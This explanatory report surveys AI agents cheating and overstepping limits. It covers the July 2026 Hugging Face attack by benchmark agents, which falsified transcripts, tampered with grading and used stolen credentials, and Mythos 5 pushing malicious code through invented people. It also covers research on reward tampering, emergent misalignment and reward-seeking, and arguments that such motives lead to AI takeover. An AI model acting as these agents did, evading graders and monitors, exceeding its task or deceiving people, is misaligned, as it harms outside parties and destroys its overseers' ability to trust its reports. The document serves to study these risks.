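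A weaker model can also influence a stronger one. In a scenario about copying a model's weights to an outside computer, GPT-5.6 Sol acted on notes from a misaligned version of itself in one of eight runs, and on notes from the smaller GPT-5 Mini in five of eight. Screening the notes or removing the memory tool reduced the spread but did not stop it, partly because agents left notes in ordinary files. Agents can also create their own ways to communicate. Those that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 set up a message board.

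Das and colleagues then placed up to 100 unrelated sessions between the two agents in ten combinations of model and scenario. The memory grew considerably in eight of these, and in five of the eight the harmful note remained almost fully effective to the end. It did not in the other three, which were the most harmful scenarios in the test. When the note told Gemini 3.1 Pro to copy its weights to an outside computer, the agent in the eleventh session recognised the note as malicious and added a warning, and the goal did not survive after that. A long run can also give aligned instances more chances to reject a harmful idea, and one warning in a shared memory may be enough to stop it.

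## What AI agents have done when their tasks were hard or impossible

An agent that can't complete its task honestly can fail, report the problem or cheat. In 2025 the AI safety organisation Palisade Research created a simple version of this situation by having language models play chess against Stockfish, a program far too strong for them. According to *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and o3 and DeepSeek's R1, edited the game's files in a substantial share of trials instead of losing. Reasoning models have learned, largely through reinforcement learning, to work through a problem in writing before they act. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which lacked this training, tried similar tricks only after a hint that normal play would fail.

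*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) looked for the same difference in eight other settings. In one, the model's valid sales fall short of its quota on the last day of the quarter, but it can log an invalid sale, such as a colleague's. In another, the file describing one of the model's tasks is empty, and it can invent an answer. The paper compared four pairs of open models, each with one model from before reinforcement learning for reasoning and one from after it. In every pair, the later model gamed its task more often, by between 32% and 170%. Some of this increase reflects ability, because the earlier models sometimes made too little progress to cheat. Offering a way to give up, or forbidding the particular exploit, reduced the cheating substantially but did not end it.

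In these tests each agent worked alone, and the most it could do was spoil its own result.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents at once. Each task names a flaw in a program, and the agent must use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves it broke in. The instructions prohibited getting the flag any other way. The benchmark's developers had not meant to include impossible tasks, but they estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into through the named flaw.

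Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research later investigated what happened. They found that about 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI described as highly persistent (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model running without its usual cybersecurity filters. OpenAI meant to isolate all the agents from one another.

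OpenAI researchers told the investigators that these models had tended to improvise message boards since at least May. On 26 June agents gained administrator access to an internal store of software packages, which agents were also using to leave each other messages. The agents' traffic caused an outage on 4 July. On 6 July OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the store, which erased the messages. It approved new experiments the next day.

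On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible noticed other agents using the store and posted a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to compute the correct flag for any task, and submitting it would have earned full marks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would check the transcript of each agent's actions and disqualify any agent that had not used the intended flaw. Most of what they did next was an attempt to get around this check, which OpenAI's scorer did not perform.

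On 9 July a second agent with the same task and a much larger budget took over the first one's notes and began to organise the others. While active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. It tried replacing the target programs with easier ones, falsifying transcripts and tampering with the grading. None of these approaches had fully worked by 13 July, when the period under investigation ended. The agents built easier versions of many targets but never got the system to use them. They learned to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contain such falsified entries, all of them small tests as far as the investigators could see.

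Some experiments were likely to end the run of any agent that tried them, so organisers recruited agents that had little budget left or believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. One agent promised to run an experiment and then tried to delay it. Another urged it to go ahead, arguing that the result would save hundreds of others, and the first agent appears to have run the experiment. After a different volunteer crashed permanently, the rest posted warnings not to repeat the test.

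The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. The company hosts AI models and data, and the agents hoped that records of earlier ExploitGym runs stored there would reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July one agent found working login credentials exposed on the internet. Early the next morning it found a way to read private files on a Hugging Face server, and hundreds of agents dropped their other projects. That afternoon another agent ran its own code on the company's servers, and by the next morning the agents had reached private databases and code. Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined in. About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

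Around 01:30 on 12 July, many agents, including the main organisers, stopped at the same moment. The investigators don't know why, but suspect that some outside process ended the agents' runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### What the agents were after

The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked. The investigators had an AI model sort the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack in its busiest hour, and an agent could have several:

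| Reason for joining | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following an assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

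The main motive for about 60 of them was to understand the scorer, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or transcripts. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check this sorting in detail.

The agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. One noted this and then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." According to the investigators, one agent recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part. Another refused to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. A third vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering, and the agent that proposed the plan obeyed.

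No agent alerted a person, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it. The agent that declined to join the attack did nothing to stop the others. In the memory experiments by Das and colleagues, by contrast, one agent's warning was enough to stop a harmful goal from spreading.

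### What people had not expected

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, has listed five things that the early reports led her to get wrong. First, she had imagined a few agents breaking out separately, or one agent with several helpers, but found 1,200 agents with no authorised connection. Second, she had thought the reported "notes" between agents were incidental, but there were several active message boards. Third, the agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn about the scorer, when she had assumed they wanted to steal answers. She was also surprised by how readily agents risked their own success to help others and how much effort they put into falsifying their transcripts.

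Researchers had written for years about AI systems deceiving their graders, so the general behaviour was not new. The route was more surprising, though OpenAI had already seen part of it. Agents had exchanged messages through the same software store in June. On the new copy, they needed only the basic access that let them install packages. Wiping the old messages did not stop agents from finding the channel again.

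Several of the ideas also occurred to more than one agent. A different group had set up a message board about five hours before the main one, and the main board's founder apparently did not know about it. Two agents separately invented personal mailboxes. At least three seem to have falsified a command's output before the agent whose method became popular. That method may have spread because the agent shared ready-made code and instructions. So these ideas were not extremely unlikely. When thousands of copies of a capable model meet the same obstacle, several may find the same way around it, and a shared message board lets the others use it.

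### How close this came to a takeover

Cotra judged that, compared with the reward hacks known six months earlier, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to a full takeover. In the scenario Cotra has in mind, agents inside an AI company would first set up a rogue deployment, in which copies of themselves keep running without the company's knowledge. They would then disable the systems meant to detect them and draw in newer, more capable models. As the company handed over more of its work, the agents would gain control of how it built its next systems, and by then governments and armed forces might depend on those systems too. In late August 2026, Cotra expected that frontier agents would probably be able to set up a rogue deployment within six months.

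Others who discussed Cotra's assessment offered a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to complete a task, and that talking to each other, hiding information and influencing the scorer were useful ways to do it. Much of the evidence fits this explanation. The falsified transcripts were meant to fool an automated scorer, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people. The agent that was the chief organiser of the cheating projects had hoped that Hugging Face's systems would be connected to its target program, and seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection.

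The sacrifices fit this reading less well, since an agent that cared only about its own score would not end its run to help others. Two facts could explain the sacrifices without assuming that the agents had any wider ambition. Many of the volunteers thought they had already lost their chance to pass, and OpenAI had trained these agents to collaborate in some settings. The investigators did not examine whether that training led to the sacrifices.

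"Half-way" is a judgement about which steps are hard. The incident is strong evidence that current agents can find unexpected routes, organise themselves in large numbers and ignore limits they understand. It provides no evidence that they wanted lasting control over anyone, so it falls outside the definition of takeover used here. But an agent could start down Cotra's route without wanting such control. If its task lasted for months and the scorer could disqualify it at any time, hiding copies of itself and disabling monitoring might help it pass. As Cotra points out, the agents in the incident could probably have hidden much better if they had been trying to deceive people.

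### The limits of the investigation

OpenAI chose the dates that the investigators could cover. The compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July, so it fell outside their remit. The remit also excluded how training had produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and could not run the research model themselves. They estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

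Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so AI agents did most of the reading. These agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the copies had lied.

The terms of the investigation are open to criticism too. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, limited the report to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and commented on its emphasis and tone. OpenAI paid no fee but supplied computing credits worth about $400,000. The investigators disclose that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that these concerns affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction.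 They stand by their conclusions and state that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions apart from the redactions they mark. Their account is far more detailed than anything outsiders could have assembled, but the company under investigation chose the questions and could withhold evidence.

### A test that reached a real developer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident later that month, while testing seven models on simulated computer networks with internet access on and the developers' cybersecurity filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35.

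In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. In another similarity to the Hugging Face attack, an agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left.

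Mistakes in the set-up of several runs also led some of these agents to believe that no solution existed within the rules. AISI notes that this does not fully explain the behaviour, because agents acted the same way in other runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended. The instructions did not forbid social engineering or attacks over the internet, because AISI had thought an explicit ban unnecessary for models with alignment training.

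Mythos 5 might have attacked because it thought the people were part of the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined this by replaying the scenario in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Its belief that it was in a test may therefore have been more of an excuse than a cause. However, the replays were themselves simulations, and the model may have recognised this. Models from other companies showed similar results.

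### How cheating spreads between agents

On the message board, agents could see hundreds of others cheating, and some gave this as a reason to cheat too. An experiment can test how much such examples matter. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had a programming problem with one wrong test, which every correct program would fail. The instructions forbade cheating on the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

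When copies of GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of each member's work, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the teams' instructions stating that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When lone agents' instructions included that sentence, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated.

Seeing a teammate's successful cheat had a much larger effect. In one experiment, Vaid varied how many accepted cheats the record contained:

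| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Agents might copy an accepted cheat because they take the acceptance as permission, or because the cheat shows them how to pass a test that honest code can't pass. To separate these effects, Vaid changed only the cheat's label. When Vaid added to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, so permission matters. But most agents still copied the cheat, which suggests that seeing the method matters too. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

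Cheating also spread without any sign of approval. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents each, planted one cheater in each network, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. The share was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest.

Cheating did not always carry over to later problems. On a second problem in the same networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time after seeing an accepted cheat, and 32% of the time after seeing an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

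Warnings reduced cheating if they came early. When a record without labels included one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest agent cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. But once the cheat was labelled as accepted in the record, 82% cheated despite a warning. This may be relevant to the Hugging Face attack, where the agents seldom objected in public and joined quickly once it was under way.

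These experiments covered only programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. They are therefore better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

### Whether newer models cheat less

One model in Vaid's study, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated. In all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that would be accepted, it reported the faulty test instead, which shows that it understood the problem and had not just failed to find the cheat. This may not hold for other models from the same company or in other settings. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

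Other reports also suggest that newer models behave better. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a December report claiming that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Newer models also behaved better than Mythos 5 in the work that followed AISI's incident. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) describes a disagreement between AISI and Anthropic over the reason, which could be better training or greater awareness of being tested. If it is awareness, the improvement might disappear when a model believes that its work is real.

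Serious incidents also seem rare across everything these models do. Anthropic found four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of about 481 million transcripts, which found no other case as severe. In many of those transcripts the model had no internet access, so the search is weak evidence of what models do when they have access and honest methods are failing. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in about a fifth of its runs in AISI's test.

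Newer models also do not always behave better than their predecessors, even when they come from a company whose latest models reportedly cheat less on other work. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI ran it through simulated cybersecurity tests with its filters off. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, and that it created fake identities to deceive developers.

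## Whether learning to cheat leads to seeking control

Ordinary training cannot reward a completed takeover, so an AI would have to learn to seek control indirectly. One proposed route starts with cheating:

1. An AI learns in training that cheating earns reward.
2. Training strengthens a general motive, such as scoring well by any means, as well as the particular tricks.
3. The motive carries over to situations unlike those in training.
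4. In some of those situations, taking control from people serves the motive better than anything else the AI could do.

The first step, learning to cheat, is well established. For example, *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with hidden loopholes, which models often learned to exploit without being told to. The later steps depend on whether such a model has learned only particular tricks or has become reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model tries to score well with its grader, whatever users or developers want, so it would look for new tricks in a new setting.

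### From flattery to reward tampering

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) tested whether minor cheating leads to worse cheating. Researchers trained a model in a series of environments, each with a more serious way to cheat than the last. In the first, the model could earn reward by echoing the user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished tasks looked finished. The researchers then placed the model in an environment it had not been trained in, where it could edit a version of its own code to raise its reward, which is called reward tampering.

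The model tampered with its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials and hid the tampering in seven of them. A control model trained only to be helpful never tried to tamper in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have done so about 137 times, so having learned to cheat earlier almost certainly caused the first model's tampering. Training the model not to flatter users reduced tampering substantially but did not eliminate it, and standard training for harmlessness made no significant difference.

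The researchers had made tampering easier for the model to find. They deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the model that it was in training, and gave it a private space to plan in. Even so, it tampered only about once in 730 trials. Training would probably miss an action that occurred once in a million trials, but tampering was far more frequent than that, so further training in an environment that rewarded it could have made it common. However, this kind of tampering raises an AI's score without giving it power over people.

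### Wider misbehaviour after reward hacking

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, used more realistic training. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming environments that Anthropic had used for its real products. The model learned to cheat in these environments, and it then misbehaved in evaluations unrelated to passing unit tests. It cooperated with malicious people, pretended to share its developers' aims, and tried to sabotage code when it worked as a coding agent. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many kinds.

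Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Preventing the hacking, making the safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting all worked better. Inoculation prompting means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable there. The model still learns to cheat, but the cheating no longer leads to much misbehaviour elsewhere.

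*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) supports this with a comparison between training runs. Misalignment rose when a model began to hack, but not in runs where the model never learned to. Models trained with inoculation prompts scored about as well as models that had never hacked. The researchers also tried to get the same effect by training a model on invented documents in which reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour. The model professed this belief, even in debates and under hostile questioning, but it still developed emergent misalignment. A model's stated beliefs about cheating may therefore be a poor predictor of how learning to cheat will affect it.

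Inoculation prompting has limits too. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common remedies for emergent misalignment can leave a model that misbehaves only when particular cues appear, so it may pass tests that lack those cues.

These results show that learning to cheat can have wide effects, but they do not show that the models wanted reward, since sabotaging a project usually earns none. A model might instead learn from cheating that it is the kind of AI that defies people, and behave that way in other situations. The success of inoculation prompting fits this explanation, because the prompt changes only whether cheating counts as disobedience, not the cheat or its reward. If so, learning to cheat could lead to hostile behaviour without reward-seeking, and giving models permission to cheat would be a surprisingly effective defence.

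### Testing whose wishes a model follows

When a grader rewards exactly what developers want, a model that follows the grader behaves just like a model that follows the developers. Stating a different preference in the prompt does not separate them reliably, because a capable model may recognise the test and do what it thinks the evaluator hopes to see. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed the models' beliefs through training instead:

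1. A language model wrote thousands of false documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals. In these, the grader prefers one thing and another party prefers the opposite.
2. The researchers trained one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. Both copies then did the same task. The more their behaviour differed in the direction of the grader's supposed preference, the more reward-seeking the model.

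The documents never described how an AI behaved, so the models had no example to imitate. The researchers needed a second party because, in early trials with only one, models tended to assume that everyone else shared that party's preference. To check the method, they trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in most tests, although the model trained to please users sometimes leaned slightly towards the grader.

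The main experiment used four checkpoints (copies saved at different stages) from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, which was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. The first preferences were trivial, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. On average over 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew during the run, whether the documents set it against users, OpenAI's leadership or European Union law. When the documents set two of these other sources against each other, the gap between their influence changed little, so later checkpoints were not just better at absorbing whatever they read. However, the rise was clear in only some of the tests, and the evidence was mixed for the realistic programming exercises in which the model worked as an agent.

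The researchers then tried a preference that mattered more. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and then choose between keeping the promise and completing its task. In the documents, the grader rewarded either finishing the task or honesty, and OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise:

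| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was less honest than the early one under the first belief and more honest under the second. A test in which the model could falsify reports to regulators showed the same pattern. In one transcript the researchers chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the unit tests would decide its grade, made the promise and broke it.

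Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks. Both had learned to pass by editing the test files. On one choice of coding style, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something broader than that trick. This is the most direct evidence for the second step of the route, though the effect seems to vary a great deal between models.

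vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, but did not find the effect. Olmo 3's training may not have made it reward-seeking. But Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training repeatedly before the method worked, and they warn that a negative result on a new model could come from a poor set-up. They also note that their evidence for a rise during training comes from a single run and mostly from short, simple tasks.

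Another company's models show signs of similar reasoning. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders increased during training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation was probably helping it score well.

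### Why varied training may favour a general motive

A trick that works in one environment is practised only there, whereas reasoning about what the grader will reward can help in almost any environment. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, formalises this kind of argument in a mathematical framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers tested the framework on several models and training set-ups. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

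To see why, suppose (with invented numbers) that training rewards 100,000 attempts, split evenly across environments, and that a habit's strength is its starting frequency times the number of rewarded attempts in which it can help. A trick that works in only one environment can help in 10,000 attempts if there are 10 environments, but in only 100 if there are 1,000. Reasoning about the grader can help in all 100,000 either way. If this reasoning starts out 100 times rarer than each narrow trick, it ends up a tenth as strong as each trick when there are 10 environments and ten times as strong when there are 1,000.

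In this example, if a kind of reasoning is ten times rarer at the start, it takes ten times as many environments to become dominant. *Physics of RL* reports a similar pattern in a more detailed toy model, where enough variety in the environments lets reward-seeking dominate even if it was very rare at first. Developers value variety because it makes models more generally capable, so they would not want to avoid the problem by training on fewer kinds of task.

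However, doing what the user intends also works across environments. Variety should therefore weaken narrow tricks relative to both honest effort and reward-seeking, but it doesn't by itself favour either of those two over the other. Reward-seeking earns more than honest effort only in environments where the grader rewards something people did not intend. If those are rare, honest effort earns almost as much, and the model's starting habits may determine which of the two the model learns. Adding more well-graded tasks can't remove an existing reward-seeking motive, though, because a competent reward-seeker would score well on those tasks too.

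### Fitness-seeking

Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, argues that reward is only one of several things such an AI might want. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* uses the term fitness-seeking for a family of motives centred on doing well in training and evaluation. An AI of this kind might want:

- a high reward for the current episode, meaning all the actions that share one reward
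- strong reinforcement of its current action alone
- lasting influence over how the AI behaves in deployment, even if this means giving up some reward now.

Mallen compares these motives with scheming, in which an AI has a long-term goal of its own and behaves well in training only to get the chance to pursue it. A schemer could score just as well, but it would need extra reasoning to check whether good behaviour still serves its goal, and training would never use the part of that reasoning that would make it stop behaving well. That part might weaken or never develop, which would leave a fitness-seeker. A third possibility is that the AI has no general motive, only many narrow habits that together score well. Mallen is not certain that fitness-seekers will arise, especially if developers use inoculation prompting.

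A fitness-seeker should be less dangerous than a schemer for several reasons. Developers can often give it what it seeks without giving up much. Copies working on different episodes have no shared goal, so one has little reason to protect another. A fitness-seeker would also probably misbehave in noticeable ways early on, because an AI that seeks reward for the current episode has no reason to wait for a better opportunity.

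Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* nevertheless describes four ways such motives could end with people losing control. Mallen calls the analysis inherently speculative.

The most immediate danger is that AI systems produce work that looks better than it is. A fitness-seeker tries to do well only in ways that someone might check, and research on AI safety is hard to check. Developers might give this research to AI systems, get convincing but poor results, and then build more powerful systems with false confidence. Mallen compares the results to a Potemkin village, an impressive front with little behind it. No AI in this scenario plans to gain control, so it isn't a takeover, but it could leave people unable to recognise one.

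The motive might also change during deployment. An AI that has always pursued reward may discover that nobody is grading it any more and have to work out what it wants instead. Mallen expects the result to be hard to predict. If even one copy adopts an ambitious long-term goal, that goal could spread to other copies through shared notes. An AI that cares only about its current reward has little reason to resist it.

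An ambitious AI or a person trying to seize power could also promise a fitness-seeker reward in return for help. The promise would be credible if whoever made it seemed likely to win, because keeping it would take almost no resources.

Finally, a very capable fitness-seeker might take control to ensure it gets what it wants. Mallen has some doubts that wanting reward on one episode would directly motivate an AI to take over the world. But an AI might not trust people to keep rewarding it, particularly during rapid change, and might decide that taking control by force would be more reliable.

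### Cotra's argument that ordinary training leads to takeover

In 2022, Ajeya Cotra made the stronger claim that takeover is more likely than not if the assumptions behind a scenario about an imagined model, Alex, hold. Cotra adopted two of these assumptions to simplify the discussion, without believing they were true: that companies race ahead and that they take only basic precautions.

Alex comes to understand that it is a model in training and learns how its human judges think. The judges make systematic mistakes, so deceiving them sometimes earns more reward than honesty. Alex therefore learns to play what Cotra calls the training game, in which it always appears safe and manipulates people when that increases its reward. In the laboratory this does limited damage, because engineers can easily shut Alex down or restore an older version.

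After deployment, people keep rewarding Alex based on whether things appear to be going well. Alex can earn more reward by changing records, threatening the people who give the rewards, or editing the rewards directly and preventing anyone from changing them back. Seizing control would let Alex keep its rewards high forever and would also serve most other goals, so Cotra's conclusion doesn't depend on exactly which motive training produced.

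Later experiments support the middle of this argument. Models reason about their graders, and the late o3 checkpoint broke promises when it believed this would earn reward. But Alex can keep its rewards high "forever", so its reward has no natural end point. Cotra's last step is much weaker if training instead produces an AI that wants only a good score on its current task.

### How far a wish for reward would go

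Researchers have observed the first three steps of the route, though the evidence for the third comes mainly from artificial tests. The fourth is an extrapolation. None of these experiments shows an AI trying to gain lasting control over people to get more reward. The closest real case is the July attack on Hugging Face, but those agents were mainly trying to get information that would help with one evaluation.

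An AI that wants only reward might be easy to dissuade from takeover. Mallen suggests that developers could satiate it by giving it most of what it wants as long as it appears to cooperate. If the AI already expects nearly full reward for cooperating, a takeover attempt would have to be almost certain to succeed for the AI to expect more from it. This protects people from an AI that is unsure of winning, but gives little protection against one vastly more capable than they are. Satiation might also make the AI less useful, and it would not satisfy any more ambitious goal the AI also had.

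The risk of takeover also depends heavily on how long the AI thinks its current task is. If it gets its reward after building a single piece of software, it has almost no time to take over first, but it could have enough time if it treats an entire deployment as one task. Developers could split large jobs into small ones with separate rewards, but Mallen expects this to make AI systems worse at working together, so companies would have a reason not to do it.

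Separate rewards should also make it harder for the copies to conspire. A reward-seeking AI that monitors another copy earns its own reward by reporting misbehaviour, and gains nothing by hiding it. The agents in the Hugging Face attack were less selfish. Some gave up their own runs to help others, and none alerted a person. But nobody had offered them a reward for reporting, so their silence does not show what a monitor would do if it were rewarded for reporting.

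Good grading can make a reward-seeker behave well, as the late o3 checkpoint did when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Better graders would therefore be useful even if they didn't change a model's motives. However, Højmark and colleagues point out that this good behaviour depends on a grader being present and accurate. A reward-seeker would also pass alignment tests if it knew what they rewarded, so passing them would be little evidence of how it behaves when nobody is grading it.

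A model may also misjudge what the grader will reward. OpenAI describes how a model can correctly recognise an alignment test but conclude that it should follow every instruction to pass, including the dangerous ones it is supposed to refuse. By the end of o3's capabilities training, its reasoning about tests and grading was sometimes so elaborate that researchers could not tell whether it thought it was in training.

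Developers who notice reward-seeking could make it harder to see by training against it. If they penalise every attempt to grab reward that they catch, the penalty would work against an AI that grabs reward openly, but not against a schemer or an AI that gives up reward now to keep its influence. Mallen argues that repeated rounds of this could select for more patient and ambitious motives, which are the most likely to lead to takeover. In Anthropic's 2024 experiment, some reward tampering survived when the researchers trained away the flattery that had come before it. This shows that removing a visible fault can leave a related one behind, but it doesn't show that the training made the model more ambitious.

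## When an AI would prefer a takeover plan it had considered

An AI that has considered a takeover plan must still choose it over its other options. Carlsmith uses the term "takeover-inclusive search" to describe how an AI comes to consider such a plan, and he has also set out what would lead an AI to choose one.

### What the AI has to care about

The AI must care at least partly about outcomes in the world, because power is useful as a means to them. It must also care about outcomes far enough ahead that it would have time to take control and use it. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that has ten minutes to finish a coding task. Hacking into other computers might help in principle, but the AI may not have time to do it.

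Developers want agents that get results, so many AI systems will probably care about outcomes. It is less clear how far ahead they will look. Much useful work takes little time, and Carlsmith sees no strong commercial argument for AI systems that care about the unlimited future. But companies will want agents that can manage a pension or help a business grow over five years. Training might also make an AI care about later outcomes than anyone intended, for instance if an AI that learned to avoid harm also tried to prevent harm in the distant future.

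### Five factors in one inequality

Suppose an AI meets both conditions and compares its best takeover plan with its best harmless option. In Carlsmith's framework, the choice depends on five factors:

- **Satisfaction (S):** how much the AI values its best harmless option.
- **Ambition (A):** how much it values the power it would have after a successful takeover, in the circumstances it would then face.
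- **Inhibition (I):** how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, such as lying or killing.
- **Chance of success (p):** its own estimate of whether the plan would work.
- **Failure aversion:** how much it dislikes a failed attempt. If F is the value of failure, a lower F means a stronger aversion.

If the AI weights each result by its probability, and pays the cost of its inhibitions whether or not it succeeds, it prefers takeover when

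pA + (1 − p)F − I > S

As long as success is worth more than failure, this is the same as

p > (S + I − F) / (A − F)

With success worth 1, the required chance of success varies widely:

| Harmless option (S) | Inhibition (I) | Failure (F) | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0 | above 95% |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | above 15% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | −1 | above 97.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | −1 | above 57.5% |
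| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | no chance is high enough |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | above 30% |

Making failure worse raises the chance of success needed to justify takeover much more for the dissatisfied AI, because the satisfied one already needs near certainty. A stronger inhibition can rule out takeover for the satisfied AI, since even guaranteed success would be worth only 0.8 to it.

Carlsmith illustrates the framework with an employee who could steal about $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it, but she would then have to live abroad under a false identity. Suppose life as a rich fugitive has a value of 1, failure has a value of 0, and guilt subtracts 0.05 either way. She should then steal only if her present life has a value below 0.45. Her ambition depends on how much she would enjoy the money in hiding, which may be much less than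 she would enjoy it at home.

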